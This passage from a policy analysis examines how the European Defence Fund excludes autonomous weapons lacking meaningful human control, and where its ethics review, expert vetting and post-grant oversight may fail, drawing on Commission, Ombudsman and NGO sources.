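In the 2024 calls, Ninja2, a project led by the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, received EUR 29.6 million for a precision munition that enemies cannot jam, according to Defense News (2025). This resistance to jamming may preserve an operator's link to the munition, or it may mean that the munition does not need one. Five smaller projects in the same round concerned drone navigation or swarming, in which many drones coordinate.

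The 2025 calls included a topic called "Drone-based affordable mass munitions", and several projects on mass-producing such munitions won funding. The topic's name could describe a drone that a pilot steers to its target by camera or one that finds the target alone, so the name isn't enough to tell whether a project falls under the exclusion.

A 2026 topic on artificial intelligence and drone swarms comes closer to the issue. According to a summary by the think tank Beyond the Horizon, it offers EUR 23 million for up to five projects, at most EUR 4.6 million each, and requires "user-friendly operator-swarm interaction". This wording implies that there is an operator, but a convenient interface does not guarantee real control, as the case of the 20 drones shows. The topic's purpose is situational awareness rather than attack.

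It is unclear whether the European Commission has ever refused a proposal under the exclusion. The Commission received 410 proposals in the 2025 calls and, according to its *EDF 2025 Call Results*, selected 57. These totals do not show why the other 353 failed, though most probably lost to better proposals. Refusals may be rare even if the exclusion works, because a consortium that knows the rule can add a human operator before applying.

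### What the exclusion leaves untouched

The exclusion does not apply to national budgets, so any army can still buy a weapon that is ineligible for the Fund. If the Fund helped to develop a munition, a member state can also pay for a later version without the operator link. The EU could not object as owner, because under Article 23 it does not own the results of development actions or hold intellectual property rights in them.

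The exclusion also does not cover exports. Under Article 20(9), the Regulation does not affect the export of products that contain the results of research actions, and Article 23(3) preserves each member state's discretion over arms exports after development actions. Recital 63 refers to the EU's common rules on arms exports, which national governments apply. A company must notify the Commission before it transfers ownership of results to an entity outside the EU and the associated countries. It must repay the grant if the transfer contravenes European security interests or the Fund's objectives, but neither ground concerns human control.

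The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not help to judge whether a project falls under the exclusion. If a company sold target-recognition software both for use in a weapon and to a police force, the Act could apply to the police use but not to the version in the weapon.

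## How a proposal passes through the ethics review, and where the review can fail

A project can fall outside the exclusion and still lose its funding on ethical grounds. Article 7 of the Regulation requires every project to comply with national, EU and international law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and with ethical principles "also reflected in" that law. The Commission must reject a proposal it considers ethically unacceptable, whatever its technical quality. But the reference to law narrows the review, because an expert who thinks it wrong in itself for a machine to decide whether a person dies would have to find that principle in a legal text, perhaps in the Charter's protection of human dignity.

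### The steps of the review

| Step | Who acts | Documents | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics self-assessment | The consortium | A questionnaire in the application | Answers that flag possible ethical issues |
| Ethics screening | The Commission, with independent experts | The self-assessment and the proposal | Clearance, conditional clearance or no clearance |
| Ethics assessment | The Commission, with independent experts | The proposal and the issues found in screening | Approval, approval with conditions, or rejection |
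| Grant agreement | The Commission and the consortium | The conclusions of the review | Binding conditions on ethically sensitive work |
| National approvals | Ethics committees, data protection authorities and similar bodies | Whatever those bodies require | Permission to start the activity |

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), a staff document that accompanies the shorter evaluation report, lists the three results of screening. "No ethics clearance" sends the proposal on to the ethics assessment rather than rejecting it. Article 7 requires that assessment "where appropriate", so the Commission has some discretion even when screening finds a serious issue.

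Conditions can cover how a consortium works as well as what it builds. If soldiers will test a headset, for example, the grant agreement might require their informed consent and a doctor on site. The consortium must obtain any national approval before the relevant activity begins, which may be long after the grant agreement takes effect. It keeps the approval on file and submits it to the Commission only on request.

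The European Commission's web page for applicants, *The European Defence Fund in detail*, links to a video and slides called "Ethics in EDF".

### What a consortium should explain about AI

For a weapon that uses artificial intelligence, the experts need to know which functions are autonomous, whether those functions could make the weapon indiscriminate, and how people keep meaningful control. A general statement that the system "uses AI" gives them almost none of this information. It helps if the consortium describes navigation, detection, target selection and attack separately, because software that chooses whom a drone attacks may bring it under the exclusion, while software that flies it along a route raises few legal problems.

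Accuracy figures can also mislead if the experts don't know where the weapon will be used. Suppose a munition's software correctly identifies 95% of soldiers and mistakes 5% of civilians for soldiers. In an area with 20 soldiers and 400 civilians, it would mark 19 soldiers and 20 civilians as targets. The consortium could truthfully report 95% accuracy on both groups, even though most of the people marked as targets would be civilians. The experts should therefore ask where the armed forces expect to use the weapon and how many civilians are likely to be there.

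The important details about human control are what the operator sees, how much time the operator has, and what the weapon does if it loses contact. A consortium that has not yet decided these details should say so, because the Commission can then make them a condition of the grant.

Some critics think no such explanation is enough. Pere Brunet's *The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds* (2024), written for the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, argues that even AI that follows the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI is not fully reliable, reproducible or explainable. Brunet wants independent non-military experts and civilian ethics committees to examine every AI system that the Fund supports. But refusing money for unreliability alone would rule out almost all military AI, and lawmakers chose a much narrower exclusion. The case for civilian reviewers does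 not depend on the argument about unreliability, since they could judge each system on its own evidence.

### Which check would catch an excluded weapon

The eligibility check under Article 10(6), which comes before the scoring, should rule out a proposal to develop an excluded weapon. The ethics review is a second check, because such a project would breach the Regulation, which is itself EU law, and so could not meet the requirements of Article 7.

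In practice, the ethics experts may be more likely to notice the problem. Eligibility staff must verify many formal matters, such as ownership and the number of countries in the consortium, and the European Commission concedes that it initially had "little technical background" in defence research. The ethics experts read the proposal with the technology's use in mind, and some of them must have recognised expertise in defence ethics. But each group may wrongly assume that the other has checked for human control.

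If an ethics expert finds that a proposed weapon does not allow meaningful human control, the expert should report the proposal as ineligible rather than suggest a condition. Requiring an operator would change the weapon itself, and it is doubtful whether the Commission may make an ineligible proposal eligible in this way.

The published figures on eligibility are too general to show whether this has happened. The European Commission found 15% of proposals inadmissible or ineligible in the 2021 calls, 12% in 2022 and 10% in 2023. *European Defence Fund 2025*, a set of Commission slides, gives the number of proposals in those years as 142, 134 and 238. That implies about 60 failures out of 514, but the percentages do not separate proposals with missing paperwork from those involving prohibited weapons. Applicants challenged eleven decisions on admissibility or eligibility in the first two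 rounds and none in the third. The Commission now tells applicants why they were rejected, so a consortium rejected under the exclusion should know the reason even if it is not made public.

### How many proposals the Commission has reviewed

According to the European Commission, 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls went through ethics screening, and it carried out six ethics assessments. If each assessment concerned a different proposal, about 4% of those screened went on to an assessment. The passage reporting these figures does not give the number of conditional clearances or rejections, so the outcomes of the six assessments cannot be determined from it.

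The figure of 142 is far below the 514 proposals submitted, which makes sense if the Commission screens only proposals that are likely to win funding. But it is also below the 155 proposals selected in those three rounds, which is puzzling because Article 7 requires screening before the parties sign a funding agreement. The Commission may have counted before it had finished with the 2023 round, or it may have made a clerical error, since 142 is also the number of proposals submitted in 2021 alone.

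In the 2025 round, the Commission received 410 proposals and selected 57. If it screened only those 57 and the 4% rate from earlier rounds held, an estimated two or three would have gone on to the closer ethics assessment. The rate could well have risen, because the 2025 calls included mass-produced munitions and other drone projects.

Article 7(2) requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible" and to cover them in its interim evaluation report. Article 29 calls more specifically for an assessment of how the Commission has implemented them. Yet the Commission's evaluation report does not discuss the ethics procedures, and the two figures above come from a short information box in the staff document. Even if the two documents form one evaluation, as the Commission could argue, a count of screenings does not show whether screening works. To judge that, readers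 would need at least the number of conditions and rejections, and some account of the problems that led to them.

### What happens after the grant agreement

The Commission's 2018 proposal for the Fund provided for ethics checks during a project and would have allowed the Commission to terminate an ethically unacceptable project "at any time". The Council's working papers from 2019 show both provisions alongside the text that replaced them. The adopted Article 7 contains neither provision and deals mainly with the period before the consortium signs its agreement. After that, it requires only that the consortium obtain its national approvals and respect the conditions in the agreement.

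The EU still allows ethics checks and reviews during civilian projects funded by Horizon Europe, its main research programme, according to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026). It is odd that a weapons programme has less follow-up than one for medicine or engineering, especially as the Fund's projects last about three years on average. In that time, a consortium might find that jamming defeats a munition's radio link and give the munition more autonomy to compensate.

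Although the 2018 wording was dropped, the Commission still has powers under the grant agreement. The standard agreement for EU programmes, which the Fund uses in an adapted form, obliges recipients to respect ethical principles and applicable law. The Commission may review a project while it is running, reduce the grant for a breach, and suspend or terminate it if the breach is serious. But it must identify an obligation that the consortium has broken, whereas the 2018 wording would have let it end a project simply because the project had become ethically unacceptable. A breach is much easier to identify if the agreement sets precise conditions, such as "the munition will abort its attack if it loses contact with the operator" rather than "the consortium will ensure appropriate human oversight".

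If the changed weapon falls under the exclusion, Article 9(7) of the Regulation provides another route. It requires a recipient to tell the Commission about any change that might call into question its compliance with the eligibility criteria, and the Commission must then decide how the change affects the funding. Because the provision is in the article on applicants, a consortium could argue that it covers only matters such as a change of owner. However, its wording is general and applies at least as well to a change that makes the project itself ineligible.

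Ordinary supervision may also reveal problems, because Commission project officers follow each project's reports and milestones. The average officer handled seven projects from the 2023 calls, few enough to know each reasonably well. But their main task is to check whether the consortium has delivered the work it promised, and they could see a munition's greater autonomy as technical progress.

### Reliance on the applicants' own account

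Brunet describes the self-assessments as "basically a box-ticking exercise". Article 7 does base the screening on the consortium's own answers, and a company that wants a grant has a reason to understate problems. Brunet also doubts that outside experts can reach a different view if they know only what the applicant has declared.

The annex to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts of interest* (2024) explains that the experts receive access to the proposals after signing a contract. They can therefore compare a consortium's questionnaire answers with its technical description, which helps them catch careless or inconsistent applicants. But because the consortium writes both documents, it can leave the same awkward fact out of each, and the comparison is then less useful.

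Brunet supports the criticism with six projects from the 2021 calls, including a naval corvette, armoured vehicles and EICACS, which concerns air combat by crewed aircraft and drones together. The six received EUR 396.7 million, about 34% of that year's awards. Brunet picked them for their size and technical variety, and one of them develops medical protection against chemical, biological and radiation attacks, so they are not a sample of the Fund's most autonomous weapons. Brunet makes a good case that outsiders cannot find out how such systems would react to unexpected situations, but does not show that the Commission approved a weapon it should have refused.

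The same report repeats an older complaint that the EU has shifted governments' responsibilities under the law of armed conflict to private applicants. This is overstated as a legal claim, since a company's self-assessment does not release any government from its obligations. The complaint is more convincing as a description of who does the work, because the company's answers determine what the Commission looks at first.

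### The dispute over secret guidance

ENAAT, a network of European groups opposed to the arms trade, collaborated on Brunet's report. To learn how the review works, it asked the Commission in May 2024 for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects from the 2021 and 2022 calls. ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund* contains the correspondence.

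According to Brunet, the Commission treated this as a request for four general documents: the guide for applicants, two guidance notes on the law of armed conflict and a description of the Fund's methodology. The guide was already public. The Commission department that runs the Fund refused to release the other three, arguing that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. ENAAT appealed, and on 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General overruled the department.

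Brunet found that the released documents were little more than lists of treaties and references. If that is right, the refusal was hard to justify, because a list of treaties reveals no military secrets. It also suggests that the experts had little written guidance on applying those treaties to a particular weapon. ENAAT did not obtain reviews of individual projects, which would show whether the experts ask good questions.

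There are better reasons to protect those, since they may describe a weapon's weaknesses or a company's trade secrets. EU rules on access to documents allow the European Commission to withhold such information. But these reasons do not apply to totals or to a summary of typical conditions without names and technical details. The Commission classifies its evaluation reports only until it has informed the applicants of the results, so classification alone would not explain permanent silence about them.

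### Who the experts are

Article 26 of the Regulation keeps the list of independent experts secret, although the Commission normally publishes the names of experts who evaluate proposals for EU money. The argument for secrecy is that experts who read unpublished weapons designs could become targets for lobbyists or foreign intelligence services. But secrecy also prevents journalists and rival applicants from pointing out conflicts of interest that the Commission has missed. The committee of member state representatives does receive the list every year, but the list is meant to show them the experts' security credentials.

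The Commission used 223 experts for technical, financial and ethics work on the 2021 to 2023 calls. Article 26 directs its recruitment towards defence ministries, public bodies, research institutes, universities, business associations and defence companies, but does not list humanitarian organisations. Every expert also needs a security clearance. The Commission reports that it lacks experts from smaller member states and that the clearance requirement excludes some valuable candidates. A philosopher or humanitarian lawyer is less likely to hold a clearance than a ministry engineer, so the requirement probably reduces the variety of backgrounds that Article 7 demands.

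The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission prevents conflicts of interest among these experts. The inquiry, OI/5/2023/KR, ended on 9 December 2024. The Ombudsman found that the Commission relied largely on what candidates said about themselves, mainly their careers and employers. The Commission had no systematic way to find out whether an expert owned shares in an applicant or had a relative working for one.

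The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has several checks for conflicts of interest. Experts fill in a survey, sign a declaration covering the proposals they evaluate, and confirm in the evaluation software that they have no conflict. Staff compare the experts' CVs with the list of applicants and may consult LinkedIn or contacts in defence ministries. Of about 300 candidates, 52 declared a possible conflict. In the 2021 round, the Commission reassigned two ethics reviewers for this reason. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had not yet used its contractual right to audit experts.

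The Ombudsman's team also inspected nine internal notes on conflicts that experts had declared. Only two contained a systematic assessment, but in all nine cases the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned. The Commission therefore seems to have responded sensibly to declared conflicts. Most of these checks would miss undeclared conflicts, however, because they depend on the expert's honesty or on knowing who employs the expert.

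The Ombudsman closed the case and suggested a signed declaration of interests, covering finances and family, and a standard template for assessing conflicts. The European Commission already requires such declarations from some other expert bodies. In June 2025 it described earlier checks on experts and a rule against using any who work for an applicant or share the nationality of the consortium's coordinator. These measures reduce bias towards an employer or a country, but they would not reveal an expert's shareholdings.

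### What the 2025 and 2026 amendments changed

The amendment of December 2025 left Article 7 unchanged. Judging by the text that the Council of the EU and Parliament had agreed in May, the simplification law of October 2026 changed neither Article 7 nor Article 26, which covers the experts, but several of its changes could affect the review.

The review can fail when small and medium-sized firms apply, because the preamble calls for much shorter application and evaluation procedures in funding rounds aimed at them. A shorter form saves a start-up time but leaves it less room to explain, for example, what its drone does without an operator. If the Commission cuts the description of the weapon, it should keep the questions on autonomy.

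Bodies other than the Commission that manage part of the Fund may now also select projects, but Article 7 still assigns ethics screening and assessment to the Commission. These bodies would therefore have to send proposals back to the Commission for the ethics review, or at least involve the Commission in it.

The new funding for tests in Ukraine is the change with the most immediate consequences. The Commission's proposal had referred to "testing on the battlefield", but the negotiators changed this to "realistic operational conditions". Because the provision is retroactive, it can benefit projects that passed their ethics screening before anyone planned to test in Ukraine. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider the conditions in which a consortium will carry out its work, but it does not require a new screening when those conditions change. Moving trials from a closed range in Sweden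 to a site near the front may expose civilians and test staff to new risks. Unless the grant agreement already covers these risks, the Commission would have to raise them itself when it approves the change.
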